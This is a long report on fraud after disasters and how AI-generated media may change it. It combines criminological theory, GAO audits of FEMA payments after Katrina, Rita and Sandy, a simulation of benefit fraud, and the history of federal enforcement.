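# Forecasting AI-enabled fraud after disasters

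## How criminology explains fraud after disasters

Disaster fraud is deception for gain that exploits a hurricane, flood, wildfire, earthquake or other emergency. Some of it takes relief money from governments, some takes savings or personal data from survivors, and some takes donations from people far away who want to help. None of it requires artificial intelligence, but AI has made it cheaper to deceive people. Software can now write a fluent personal message, copy a voice or produce a photograph of a flooded kitchen for almost nothing. Text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters are called *synthetic media*. Whether AI will make fraud after the next large disaster much bigger, or mostly change how it looks, depends partly on why disasters attract fraud and why some seem to attract less crime than expected. Criminologists have studied both questions for decades.

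Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies hand out billions of dollars after disasters and auditors publish what went wrong. American findings may not apply to countries that have small relief programmes or pay through different channels.

### Who loses the money

The May 2026 report *Disaster Assistance Scams*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, uses "scam" for deception of individuals and treats schemes against government programmes separately. On that basis, a *disaster scam* means deceiving a survivor or donor into giving money or personal data after a disaster, and *benefit fraud* means obtaining relief money from a government programme through false claims or a stolen identity. Federal and state staff told GAO that they use "fraud" and "scam" interchangeably, which makes their complaint figures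 hard to combine.

Auditors also use a wider term, *improper payment*, for a payment that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. If a clerk pays the same family twice by mistake, the second payment is improper but not fraudulent.

| Kind of fraud | What the offender does | Who loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | Claims relief for a loss that never happened, claims twice, or claims in someone else's name | The relief programme, and any survivor whose name the offender used |
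| Contractor | Takes a deposit for repairs, then does bad work or none | Homeowner |
| Charity | Collects for a false cause, or keeps some or all of the donations | Donor |
| Impersonation | Poses as a government official or aid worker to get money or data | Survivor |
| Insurance | Files a false claim, or poses as an insurer's representative | Insurer in the one case, survivor in the other |
| Rental | Advertises a home that does not exist or is not for rent | Household that needs somewhere to live |

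Identity theft can harm both survivors and aid agencies. The offender uses a survivor's name, address and Social Security number (the US national identifier) to claim aid, so the agency has already paid someone else when the real survivor applies. Offenders can also get such data from responders. *Natural catastrophe and disaster fraud* (Brody and Kimball, 2006) reports that shortly after Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005, two men posing as Salvation Army workers got personal information from more than 2,500 police officers, firefighters, sheriff's deputies and FBI agents. Many of these people dealt with liars in their work, but the men still deceived them by using a trusted charity's name in a chaotic week.

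The mix of frauds varies with the type of disaster. Tornadoes damage houses and scatter debris, which attracts unlicensed contractors. A state emergency office told GAO that flood repairs usually finish fairly quickly, while rebuilding after a fire can take two or three years, which gives scammers more time.

### Offenders, targets and guardians

The most common explanation of fraud after disasters is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. They argued that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all in the same place at the same time. If any of these conditions is not met, the crime probably does not happen. One attraction of the theory is that it can explain a rise in crime without assuming that people have become more inclined to commit it. Cohen and Felson argued that burglary rose in the United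 States during decades of growing prosperity because more people spent the day away from home and their houses held more things worth stealing.

A *guardian* is any person, check or system whose presence makes a crime harder, such as a claims reviewer, a bank's payment check, or a neighbour who asks about an unfamiliar van. Disasters remove guardians. Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, noted as storms hit Texas and Florida that officials often skip the home inspections that would verify damage, because inspections take too long or inspectors cannot reach the area. An applicant can then invent roof damage without anyone inspecting the roof.

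Cohen and Felson wrote about physical places, whereas much fraud runs through a channel such as a phone line, an online application form or a payment app. The offender and target can be far apart, and the relevant guardian is whoever watches the channel. For benefit fraud, Lin, El-Tawil and Aguirre (2020), in *Computational Simulation of Benefit Fraud and Community Resilience*, treat relief organisations as the targets, applicants as potential offenders and government investigators as the guardians. Criminologists use the term *opportunity structure* for the conditions that make a crime possible and worthwhile: who can target whom, and how much effort, money and risk that involves.

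Relief money itself seems to be part of what attracts fraud. *Fraud in disaster* (Aguirre and Lane, 2019) reviews work by economists, including Russell Sobel and Peter Leeson, who found more corruption in US states that received more disaster aid. This is a correlation, but Aguirre and Lane report that it holds across different data, measures and controls.

### What makes an attempt worthwhile

Cohen and Felson largely took the offender's motive for granted. Rational choice theory, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke set out in 1986, fills the gap with a calculation. Offenders weigh effort, risk and reward as they perceive them, and go ahead if the balance looks good. As a rough formula, an attempt pays when

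p × G > c + q × L

where p is the chance that it succeeds, G the gain, c the cost of making it, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows. Suppose one person in a thousand who reads a fake hurricane appeal sends $200. Each message is then worth 20 cents, and the scheme makes sense only if writing and sending one costs less than that, with a margin for the risk. A letter that someone researches and writes by hand fails the test. If a machine can do the same work for a cent, the letter passes.

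Relief agencies control some of these quantities. Kelly Frailing (2016), in *Understanding crime in communities after disaster*, finds fewer cases of clear-cut fraud when benefits are harder to obtain. In Harper and Frailing's *Crime and Criminal Justice in Disaster* (2012), she compares the federal Victim Compensation Fund after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) payments after Katrina, and the compensation fund for BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Families claiming on the 11 September fund had to document a death or an injury and the resulting loss of earnings. FEMA's fast-track aid after Katrina used a telephone registration system that Aguirre and Lane call broken.

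Comparing three funds cannot separate the effect of how hard it was to claim from the effects of their other differences, such as how many people could plausibly say they qualified. Still, the pattern is what the formula implies, since paperwork raises c and checking raises q. But paperwork also makes claiming harder for honest survivors. In testimony on Katrina relief, GAO (2006) described the tension between getting money to victims quickly and keeping it from everyone else.

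Situational crime prevention, largely Clarke's work, is an attempt to avoid that dilemma by changing the setting rather than the offender's character, so that the offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. Frailing proposes a computerised cross-check shared among the agencies that distribute benefits, which could catch duplicate claims without delaying genuine ones. New Zealand's Counter Fraud Centre, in *5 Principles of fraud control in disaster management*, advises relief agencies to accept from the start that fraud is likely, to involve fraud staff in designing the programme, and to use "low-friction" countermeasures, which in practice means checks that genuine applicants barely notice.

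To decide where a check belongs, analysts write out a *crime script*, Cornish's term for the sequence of steps an offence requires. For benefit fraud with a stolen identity, the script might run like this:

1. Get the name, address and Social Security number of someone who lives in the disaster area.
2. Register for aid in that name.
3. Get past the identity check and supply whatever proof of damage the agency wants.
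4. Direct the payment to an account or card that the offender controls.
5. Withdraw or move the money before anyone objects.

Steps 4 and 5 are the *cash-out*, which turns a successful deception into money the offender controls. A forged photograph of flood damage helps at step 3 but not at step 5. A charity scam has a different script (put up an appeal, reach donors, persuade them, take the money, cash out) and depends far more on persuasion.

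Lin and colleagues built several of these ideas into a simulation. Each simulated day, householders decide whether to apply for aid, reviewers approve applications or pass them on, and investigators look into the suspicious ones. Reviewers and investigators err in both directions, flagging honest claims and waving through false ones. In slightly simplified notation, the chance that a householder files a false or duplicate claim on day t is

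P(t) = P₀ × [w₁C(t) + w₂S(t) + w₃D(t) + w₄E(t)]

Here P₀ is a starting probability and the w's are weights. C is community cohesion, S is the local criminal subculture, D is the disaster's financial demands on the household, and E is the householder's experience of fraud. Each of these four factors runs from −1 (discourages fraud) to 1 (encourages it). After calibrating the model on FEMA data from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, Lin and colleagues found that fewer review errors, smaller financial demands and more oversight could reduce losses.

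The model covers only residents. Lin and colleagues left criminals from outside the area, organised groups and identity thieves to later research, and these offenders probably benefit most from easier forgery.

### The case that disasters reduce crime

The cohesion term in that equation comes from a rival tradition. During the Cold War, the American government and military wanted to know whether a nuclear attack would cause panic and crime. Social scientists studied real disasters to find out, and mostly saw people helping one another. The sociologist Charles Fritz called this a *therapeutic community*. Van Brown (2026) summarises Fritz's reasons in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*: people set aside quarrels to survive, seeing suffering evokes empathy, and the upheaval creates a chance for social change. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes added several more, including an external threat,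 agreement on what is urgent, and a temporary loss of status differences.

Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, brought this tradition into conflict with routine activity theory. For *Routine Activities and Social Control in the Aftermath of a Natural Catastrophe*, Cromwell, Dunham and colleagues (1995) interviewed 101 residents of neighbourhoods in the storm's path, 60 police officers and other officials, and 10 people arrested for hurricane-related offences. In some towns the storm had paralysed all formal social control for weeks, and outsiders who might reasonably count as motivated offenders had arrived. Routine activity theory implies that crime should have jumped, but as far as the interviews could show, it did not. Cromwell and colleagues concluded that informal control had expanded to fill the gap, in line with the sociologist Donald Black's theory that law grows where other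 social control shrinks, and vice versa.

This supports routine activity theory more than it refutes it, because neighbours are guardians too. But neighbours offer much less protection against fraud. A neighbour on a porch can see a stranger at a window, but can't see a false claim that someone files from another state or hear the call in which a supposed FEMA officer asks for a bank account number. Solidarity might even help scammers, since people who have just watched strangers behave generously may be more willing to trust the next one. That is conjecture, and the Andrew interviews did not test it.

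Studies of county statistics disagree about whether crime rises after disasters. *Natural Disasters and Social Order* (Zahran and colleagues, 2009) compared Florida counties and found that disasters lowered reported property crime, violent crime and index crime (the set of serious offences that the FBI tracks), while reports of domestic violence rose. *Longitudinal and Geographic Analysis of the Relationship Between Natural Disasters and Crime* (Prelog, 2012) used 14 years of data from counties across the continental United States and found more crime where disasters were larger, though not in every category. *Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Crime* (Jevtic, Gall and colleagues, 2024) attributes such conflicting results to research on single disasters, so it covers hazards from 1991 to 2018, including those that caused as little as $1,000 in damage. A companion paper,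 *Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of (Violent) Crime* (Delos Santos, Boyle and colleagues), tested different time scales because recent research suggests that the amount and type of crime may vary with the phase of the emergency.

A forecaster of fraud can stay neutral in this dispute. The index crimes include offences like burglary, car theft and assault, but not fraud, so the Florida and national results could both be right and still not show whether false claims or fake charities become more common. Van Brown explains disaster crime mainly by the poverty and strain that existed beforehand, but concedes that this cannot fully explain fraud and scams on survivors, which are opportunistic.

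### When the fraud comes

Disaster researchers often divide events into phases. One scheme runs from warning through impact and emergency to recovery. In another, each phase lasts about ten times as long as the one before. William Thornton and Lydia Voigt found that any crime can occur in more than one phase when they tried to assign each crime to a single one.

Aguirre and Lane therefore measured time in months instead of phases. They calculated the time from disaster to arrest in 275 of the 1,438 cases that a federal task force had charged after Katrina, Rita and the BP spill. The average was 49 months, and most cases fell between 20 and 60 months. Losses per case tended to be lower in the first two years. They concluded that fraud begins almost at once, continues throughout, and grows costlier over time.

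The part of that conclusion about early fraud is safer. Arrests cannot come before offences, so a $15,000 fraud that led to an arrest within weeks of the disaster must have happened within those weeks. The claim about growing cost is weaker, because Aguirre and Lane had no offence dates and large frauds may take longer to investigate. In their regression, a tenfold increase in the money lost was associated with less than three extra months before arrest, a small difference given the average of 49 months. GAO's point about rebuilding times is better evidence that fraud continues long after a disaster, at least for contractor scams.

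Timing also narrows the disagreement over solidarity. The sociologist Randall Collins estimated that solidarity in the United States after 11 September stayed high for two to three months and declined towards normal by six to nine months. Aguirre and Lane do not dispute that crime falls immediately after a disaster, but most of the frauds in their sample led to arrests long after any such solidarity would have faded.

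### Surge and displacement

Aguirre and Lane acknowledge that they lack figures for fraud against public agencies before the disasters, so nobody can say how much of the fraud the disasters caused. A *surge* is fraud above what the same period would have seen without the crisis, so measuring one always requires estimating how much fraud there would have been otherwise. Such estimates are difficult even for burglary. In *More Evidence and Future Considerations for a Criminology of Disaster*, Frailing and Harper compare burglaries in Houston in the week of Hurricane Harvey in 2017 with the same week in the two previous years, a reasonable if rough baseline, and find an increase. For San Juan, Puerto Rico, they compare the month of Hurricane Maria with the same month a year later, but the city was still living with the storm's effects then.

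*Crime displacement*, in which offenders switch from one kind of fraud, theme or target to another, makes the estimate harder because total fraud changes less than it seems to. If investigators count 1,000 hurricane-themed scams in a month, but the people behind 700 of them would otherwise have sent fake parcel notices, the hurricane added only 300 scams. Blocking the hurricane appeals would send many of those offenders back to parcel scams. The COVID-19 pandemic lasted far longer than any storm, which gave researchers a chance to look for this kind of switching. Fraud against relief programmes is a partial exception. The money was not available to steal before the disaster, so the government's loss is new even if the offender gave up another fraud to pursue it.

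A forecast that ignores this distinction will count relabelled scams as new harm, and it will attribute to the disaster any rise that AI has caused in all fraud year-round. A forecast should compare fraud after a hurricane in 2027 with fraud in an ordinary month of 2027.

Routine activity theory divides the effect of AI into three parts that can be tested against the cases. Synthetic media may add offenders by letting people commit frauds for which they lacked the language or forging skills. If so, prosecutors should be charging people with no record of this kind of crime. Synthetic media may also add reachable targets by making it worthwhile to write personally to survivors and donors who were previously not worth the effort. If so, each offender should be contacting many more people. Finally, it may weaken guardians, such as reviewers, banks and wary relatives, by leaving them unable to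 tell real photographs or voices from false ones. If so, a larger share of attempts should succeed.

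## Hurricanes Katrina and Rita: fraud in aid payments

Hurricane Katrina reached the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and Hurricane Rita followed on 24 September. FEMA received more than 2.4 million applications for help and paid out about $7 billion, roughly five times what it had paid after the four hurricanes of 2004. Over the next year, auditors identified which safeguards were missing and estimated a range for how much had gone to people who weren't entitled to it. The fraud did not require synthetic media, so the case also provides a baseline for benefit fraud without it.

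### How FEMA paid survivors

The money came from FEMA's Individuals and Households Program, which helps survivors with rent, repairs, lost belongings and other needs they can't otherwise meet. In 2005 a household could receive at most $26,200. In an ordinary disaster, a survivor applies by phone, online or at a relief centre. Before FEMA pays, an inspector visits to confirm that the home is damaged and that the applicant owns it or lives there.

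After the 2004 hurricanes, the inspector's report arrived an average of four or five days after the application. The average wait was about 33 days after Katrina and about 25 after Rita, according to GAO's *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2006). Inspectors could not reach many of the homes, and their residents had scattered across all 50 states. FEMA already had staff working on 38 other disasters. It doubled its usual force of contract inspectors to about 4,000 and still did not have enough.

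FEMA's *expedited assistance* gave $2,000 to households that the storms had driven from their homes, without first requiring proof of loss or an inspection. Gregory Kutz, who ran forensic audits at GAO, told the Senate in *Expedited Assistance for Victims of Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2006) that these payments had reached $2.3 billion by mid-December 2005, or 44% of everything the wider aid programme had paid by then. Most of the money went out as cheques or bank transfers, and about 11,000 people got debit cards at three relief centres in Texas.

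FEMA relaxed its procedures for later payments too. It gave Katrina survivors a flat $2,358 advance for three months' rent, based on the national average for a two-bedroom apartment. In the worst-hit parts of Louisiana and Mississippi, it judged damage from satellite or aerial images instead of sending inspectors.

### How false claims got through

People who applied on FEMA's website had to give a name, date of birth and Social Security number. While they waited, a contractor checked that the number existed, matched the name and did not belong to a dead person, then asked further questions to confirm their identity. The website advised applicants who failed these checks to phone FEMA, which did not check the identity of anyone who phoned. FEMA also kept no list of the people its website had turned away. More than 1.5 million of the 2.5 million registrations were made by phone.

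GAO's investigators applied for aid online and by phone, using invented names and addresses. The website rejected every application, but when they gave the same details over the phone, FEMA sent them $2,000 cheques. The website's check therefore mostly led dishonest applicants to apply by phone instead. FEMA officials told the auditors that they had already asked for a system change to check callers, but that budget limits and other considerations had delayed it past the hurricane season. The auditors never received documents confirming this.

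FEMA's computer system flagged nearly 900,000 registrations as possible duplicates and froze them until staff could review them. Kutz thought this had probably stopped hundreds of thousands of payments, but the reviewers also released some payments that they should have stopped. One person registered after Rita and then, about ten days later, registered at least seven more times with the same name, Social Security number and current address. The system flagged at least seven of these registrations, but FEMA paid all eight.

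Nobody checked that a damaged home existed before paying aid for it. Investigators tried to visit more than 200 addresses from 20 groups of suspicious claims and found that about 80 were bogus, including vacant lots and flat numbers that did not exist in the building. Because they chose claims that looked suspicious, this proportion does not apply to claims in general. They could not tell whether a home had stood at about 15 other addresses, because the storms had destroyed so many houses. *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita Disaster Relief* (Kutz and Ryan, 2006) describes a person who received about $139,000 using 13 Social Security numbers, and a resident of West Virginia who collected rent money for a home inside a New Orleans cemetery. FEMA also made more than 2,000 payments, worth about $5.3 million, to people who gave a post office box as their damaged residence, though some of them may have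 been genuine survivors who gave a mailing address.

The most telling of GAO's undercover claims concerned an empty lot in Louisiana. FEMA told the investigators that an inspection had confirmed the damage, when in fact it had only consulted images of the area. It did notice that it couldn't confirm that the applicant had lived there. The investigators sent a fake driver's licence showing the address, and FEMA accepted it and paid $2,358 in rent. An inspector from another agency, the Small Business Administration, then reported that the property did not exist. FEMA sent another cheque anyway, which brought the rent it had paid on that lot to about $6,000. Two checks had worked, but nobody acted on one of them, and a document that merely looked right had got round the other. (Checks of that second kind are the ones that AI forgery threatens most.)

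In a second testimony with the same main title, in December 2006, Kutz and Ryan reported that FEMA had disabled an alert that would have flagged people claiming for the same home after both hurricanes. The agency did so because staff would have had to review each flagged case by hand, delaying many eligible payments. FEMA paid about 7,600 people twice for the same property, at a cost of nearly $20 million.

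Many of the wrong payments involved no deceit. FEMA paid at least $3 million to more than 500 foreign students at four universities, although US law bars people on student visas from this aid. Several students said they had told FEMA about their visas and that its staff had assured them they qualified. One student's file contained a copy of the visa with the note "Proof of Qualified Alien" beside it. FEMA also paid nearly $17 million in rent to people already living in trailers it had provided. Some had certified a need they did not have, but FEMA had also failed to tell people clearly that they could not receive both.

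### How much of the money was improper

To estimate how common the problem was, GAO also drew a random sample of 250 from the 2.6 million payments, worth $6.3 billion in total, that FEMA had made by mid-February 2006. Recipients had already returned three of the 250, which GAO set aside. It investigated the other 247 by visiting addresses, questioning residents, neighbours and postal officials, and comparing the registrations with Social Security and public records.

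Thirty-nine of the sampled payments (16%) failed at least one check. In 26 cases, the registrant had not been living at the damaged address when the storm came, or the address could not have been a home. Twelve registrations repeated details from an earlier one. Three addresses did not exist, and two Social Security numbers were invalid. These counts add up to more than 39 because some payments failed on more than one ground. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bad payments is 12% to 21%.

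GAO estimated the dollar total by adding up the failed payments in its sample and multiplying by about 10,500, the number of payments each sampled one represented. The estimate was $1 billion, with an interval from $600 million to $1.4 billion, or about 10% to 22% of the money. This implies that the failed payments in the sample totaled a little under $100,000, which explains why the interval is so wide.

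GAO's figure for "improper and potentially fraudulent" payments includes honest mistakes, so it is not a fraud rate. It also misses several kinds of fraud because GAO tested only identities, addresses and duplicates. GAO did not check whether the home was damaged or whether insurance had already paid for the damage. One person in the sample told investigators that the hurricane had not damaged his property, and GAO still counted his $2,000 as a valid payment. Someone using a real survivor's stolen name, number and address could also have passed. GAO thought its estimate of improper payments was probably too low, which seems right, but nobody knows how much of the billion dollars was fraud.

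FEMA rejected the estimate, saying that fraud in the programme had historically run at 1% to 3%, that GAO would not show it the sampled cases, and that some of the payments might be legitimate, for example where the storm had separated a family and each part had its own claim. GAO replied that it had not counted such families as duplicates, and that it was withholding the cases because it was passing them to the Hurricane Katrina Fraud Task Force, whose prosecutions were already under way. It also pointed out that the 1% to 3% covered only the overpayments that FEMA's own procedures had found. GAO's argument is stronger, since an agency that does not check addresses will not find many false ones. By November 2006 FEMA had itself identified about $290 million in overpayments, around 4% of what it had paid and already above its historical range.

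The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, produced a middle figure. Lin and colleagues cite its 2006 accountability report, which used a different sampling method and put improper payments at 8.56%, or $450 million, by 1 March 2006. That is below GAO's range and implies total payments of about $5.3 billion rather than $6.3 billion, so the two agencies may not have been measuring the same payments.

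In GAO's sample, expedited payments seem to have failed about as often as the later payments for rent, repairs and belongings, which FEMA said had to meet much stricter requirements. Expedited payments made up 17 of the 39 failures, or 44%. They were also about 44% of all payments, since $2.3 billion at $2,000 each is about 1.15 million of the 2.6 million payments. The auditors said that they had expected a high number of expedited failures because FEMA made those payments quickly and usually without an inspection. The sample is small, so the true failure rates could easily differ by several percentage points, but the similarity suggests that the later checks added little. One likely reason is that a false registration accepted at the start could then be used to get every other kind of aid.

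### Getting the money back

By November 2006, FEMA had collected about $7 million, which was 2.4% of the $290 million and less than 1% of GAO's $1 billion estimate. FEMA had made six payments on five registrations that GAO submitted for fictitious survivors, and it never wrote to ask for any of that money back.

FEMA may have recovered more than the $7 million. GAO also records that FEMA reported recouping about $16.8 million by July 2006 from people it had paid twice through debit cards, cheques and transfers. The two figures presumably cover different things, since FEMA gave the smaller total four months later. Even together, they come to under $25 million.

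Lin and colleagues report that a lawsuit and other difficulties then suspended collection from June 2007 to January 2011, by which time FEMA had identified more than $621.6 million in potentially improper payments. It isn't clear that all of this came from Katrina and Rita. If most of it did, FEMA's own count had reached the lower end of the range it had called unlikely in 2006.

### What had changed by Hurricane Sandy

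Hurricane Sandy struck the north-eastern United States in October 2012. By August 2014 FEMA had paid more than $1.4 billion to almost 183,000 survivors, according to GAO's *Hurricane Sandy* (2014), and GAO judged that $39 million of it, or about 3%, was at risk of being improper or fraudulent. The Regulatory Review's *Lessons Learned from Katrina and Sandy* sets this beside the 10% to 22% for Katrina and credits the new checks. Government Executive likewise reports GAO's view that identity checks at registration had brought the rate down. FEMA had made some of the changes within a year of Katrina and others later:

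| Check | Katrina and Rita, 2005 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Website applicants only | Validation when people register |
| Damaged address | None at registration | A service confirms that the address is valid and that the applicant lives there (2006) |
| Post office boxes | Accepted as damaged homes | System refuses them (2006) |
| Inspection | After the first payment, with images in place of visits in the worst areas | Contractors visited homes to verify identity, residence and that Sandy had caused the damage |
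| First fast payment | $2,000 | Maximum of $500 (2006) |
| Private insurance | Applicant's word | Some data sharing with states, but still largely the applicant's word |

The fall from 16% to 3% probably exaggerates the improvement. In 2006 investigators knocked on doors and asked neighbours whether they knew of the registrant. For Sandy, GAO said that nobody could tell whether the $39 million was definitely improper without inspecting each payment, according to the homeland security news site HSToday. The figure could be too high or too low. FEMA reviewed the cases and said that at least $6.1 million of the money was proper, but a method without site visits would miss people who claimed for real houses they had never lived in, the largest group in the Katrina sample. Sandy was also a much smaller job for FEMA, with a fifth of the money to pay out.

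Insurance is the biggest gap in these estimates. DHS OIG (2015), a report by the homeland security department's inspector general, found that FEMA had paid more than $250 million, about 18% of all Sandy aid, to over 29,000 applicants who may have had private insurance. FEMA had no reliable database of policies and relied on what applicants told it. Many of these people were surely entitled to the money, since ordinary American home insurance usually excludes floods, so $250 million is an upper limit on the improper payments to this group, and the actual amount is unknown. But it's large enough that the 3% figure should not be treated as a full estimate of Sandy's improper payments. GAO had not tested for insurance after Katrina either, so both estimates are incomplete.

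FEMA pursued overpayments after Sandy. Claims Journal's *FEMA Seeks Return of Close to $5.8M in Sandy Aid* (2014) carries an Associated Press report that the agency was reviewing about 4,500 households and had asked around 850 of them to return $5.8 million. Most such cases involve people who broke the rules by mistake. The letters arrived nearly two years after the storm.

Despite these doubts, the direction of change is believable, because the new address and identity checks targeted the most common failures in the 2006 sample, which were false residences and duplicates.

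### When speed and accuracy conflict

David Paulison, who headed FEMA in 2006, wrote to GAO that Katrina had left the agency with an "unsavory dilemma" between delaying aid until it had verified everyone and paying quickly while accepting that some people would exploit the aid. GAO thought FEMA could have had effective controls and still paid quickly. Governments faced the same dispute on a far larger scale in the pandemic relief programmes of 2020.

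Whether a fraud check delays aid seems to depend on the check. FEMA's website checked identities while applicants were still at the screen, so running the same check on callers would have delayed almost nobody. Refusing post office boxes takes no time. But the website check relied on public records that contained errors. Nearly 60 people passed it with invalid numbers as a result, and such errors must sometimes block real survivors too. Those survivors need another way to prove who they are, but it can't be a phone line with no identity check.

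Paulison's dilemma was real for checks that required a person to review each case. Reviewing every claim that covered both hurricanes would have delayed aid to many eligible households to save $20 million, about 0.3% of the money FEMA paid. If FEMA had waited for inspections, families who had left home with nothing would have gone about a month without the first $2,000. FEMA later cut the fast payment to $500, which reduces what a thief can gain from a false claim but also reduces the help an honest family gets in the first week.

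### A simulation of benefit fraud

Lin, El-Tawil and Aguirre built their model partly to study this trade-off. The model is *agent-based*, meaning that it simulates what each householder, reviewer and investigator does each day and adds up the results. Investigators sometimes check claims that reviewers have approved. If they identify a false claim, they freeze it and bar the claimant from applying again.

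For Katrina and Rita, Lin and colleagues assumed 1.3 million householders, 3,000 reviewers who each handle about five applications a day, and 1,000 investigators who each handle about 2.4. Householders can apply for 426 days. Reviewers approve every false claim in the first two weeks, 80% from day 15 to day 45, and 60% after that, because FEMA has had time to hire and train people. As reviewers become stricter, the share of honest claims they wrongly flag rises from zero to 5%. As a simplification, investigators never make mistakes.

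In this run all four weights equal 1, so the formula given earlier for the chance of a false or duplicate claim shortens to P = P₀ × (C + S + D + E). The terms for financial need (D) and experience of fraud (E) have their own formulas:

D = L × T / 8, up to a maximum of 1

E = 0.2 × N, up to a maximum of 1

L is the level of damage to the home, from 1 (none) to 4 (destroyed), T is the number of weeks the household has gone without aid, and N is the number of its applications that FEMA has approved. No records existed for measuring community cohesion (C) or criminal subculture (S), so Lin and colleagues drew curves that seemed reasonable in theory. C starts below zero, because neighbours are helping one another, and returns to zero. S starts high and declines. Each householder's values vary at random around the curves.

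In this example, a household has minor damage (L = 2) and a starting probability P₀ of 1%. About 81% of the simulated households are in this group. The household receives nothing for four weeks, and then FEMA pays its first claim. The values for C and S are only illustrative, and T is assumed to stop counting once the money arrives.

| Time | C | S | D | E | Sum | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
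| End of week 2, no aid yet | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| End of week 4, no aid yet | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Week 10, one claim approved | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4% |

The chance more than triples between week 2 and week 10. Early on, solidarity nearly cancels out the pressures, but then it fades while need builds up, and the first success makes a second claim a little more tempting. Even small percentages matter because the householder faces the decision again every day for more than a year. In this equation, prompt payment reduces a household's motive to cheat. If FEMA had paid at the end of week 2, D would have stayed at 0.5 and the chance in week 10 would be 0.9%.

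The treatment of undamaged households is hard to defend. A household with no damage has L = 1, so after eight weeks without aid its financial need reaches the same maximum as that of a family whose house the storm destroyed.

### How well the simulation fits

Lin and colleagues adjusted the model's inputs until its output resembled FEMA's records. Because about 65% of real registrations arrived in the first month, they set householders' daily chance of completing an application at 30% at first and 8% later. Setting the number of reviewers at 3,000 reproduced the pace of payment. The starting probability, P₀, has the most effect on fraud. Values of 0.6%, 1.0% and 1.5% give final improper payment rates of 8.3%, 13.0% and 18.3%. The first rate is close to the Department of Homeland Security's 8.56%, and the other two fall inside GAO's range.

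This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the output is nearly proportional to P₀, which nobody has measured. A modeller could get almost any rate by choosing P₀. Lin and colleagues also found that investigators in the model detect $312 million of improper payments by the fifteenth month, compared with the $290 million FEMA had found by then. That is a somewhat better test, although the number of investigators and their working speed were also assumed.

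Fraud in the simulation comes in three phases. It rises slowly for the first two months, when most applicants are in real need and solidarity is strong. It then rises sharply for about a month, as people realise that cheating works and those who have had one payment try for another. Finally, it levels off as reviewers and investigators catch up. The timing depends heavily on the queue of applications. Three thousand reviewers, each handling five applications a day, can process 15,000 a day, so a single claim from each household would keep them busy for nearly three months. The sharp rise came later when Lin and colleagues made the disaster worse and sooner when they made the reviewers faster.

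They acknowledge that nobody can check this timing, because only final totals exist and the jump follows directly from the parameters they chose. They point out that Aguirre and Lane had also found distinct phases in disaster fraud. But Benigno Aguirre is an author of both papers, and the earlier one measured arrests, which came on average about four years after the disaster.

GAO's sample is a rough test of the model, and it counts against the first phase. FEMA had paid out more than $2.4 billion by 30 September 2005, and much of that was probably expedited aid. If fraud stayed low for two months, expedited payments should have been improper less often than the rest, but they seem to have been improper at about the same rate. Improper payments include mistakes, so this does not refute the model, but it suggests that people ready to make false claims did not wait for solidarity to fade.

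### Which changes made a difference

In a second set of runs, Lin and colleagues invented a community of one million households and varied one input at a time. They recorded the improper payment rate and how long it took for 95% of households with losses to receive their money.

More accurate review had the clearest benefit. When reviewers missed 15% to 25% of false claims instead of 60% to 100%, the improper payment rate fell substantially and honest households were not delayed. Part of that result comes from the model's design, which holds review speed fixed as accuracy improves. Lin and colleagues note that stricter review might take longer, and that they did not test changes in accuracy and speed together. Doubling the number of investigators from 2,000 to 4,000 also reduced the rate, with almost no effect on waiting times because their work does not hold up the queue.

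In these runs, faster review got money to survivors sooner and raised the improper payment rate slightly. Prompt payment lowers need, as the worked example showed, but it also gives a successful cheat more time to file again, and the second effect seems to have been slightly larger. If real programmes behave this way, paying quickly adds only modestly to improper payments, and an agency would do better to improve its checks than to slow down. That fits GAO's position more than Paulison's, though the result comes from a model and not from an actual relief effort.

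The social terms in the equation had less effect than the theories behind them might suggest. Switching cohesion, subculture and experience on and off moved the final rate only between 6.9% and 10.9%. More severe disasters led to slower payments and a higher rate of improper payments, because the same number of staff had to handle more claims.

Lin and colleagues say their results are not truly predictive. The weights, the two social curves and the reviewers' error rates are assumptions, and the model covers only two kinds of fraud, repeated claims and claims for undamaged homes. It leaves out people who exaggerate real damage, and the outsiders and identity thieves already mentioned.

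The model's omission of outsiders affects its calibration as well as its scope. Only 12 of the 39 failures in GAO's sample were duplicates. Most involved people who had not been living at the address they claimed for, and GAO's other cases included a resident of West Virginia and a person using 13 Social Security numbers. Lin and colleagues fitted their model to totals that include such people, so it attributes outsiders' fraud to local householders and makes residents look more dishonest than they were. Raising P₀ would not be enough to account for outsiders, because an identity thief in another state has no damaged house and no neighbours in the disaster area, so two of the equation's four terms, need and cohesion, would not apply to him.

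## Twenty years of disaster fraud enforcement

FEMA recovered so little of the money it wrongly paid after Katrina that criminal charges were probably the main risk for anyone who had lied to get it. On 8 September 2005, ten days after the storm reached the coast, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales created the Hurricane Katrina Fraud Task Force to bring those charges. By late 2011 federal prosecutors had charged more than 1,400 people. The task force's complaint centre kept taking reports of disaster fraud until 31 March 2026, when the Justice Department closed it. A week later the department created a division aimed mainly at fraud against government programmes.

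### The Hurricane Katrina Fraud Task Force

The task force coordinated the work of other agencies. US Attorneys, who run the federal prosecutors' offices in each district, brought most of the cases. The investigators came from the FBI, the Postal Inspection Service, the Secret Service and about 20 inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud and waste in federal agencies. The task force also included the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer complaints, and the national associations of state attorneys general and district attorneys. FEMA gave investigators access to its database of applicants, which the task force called vital.

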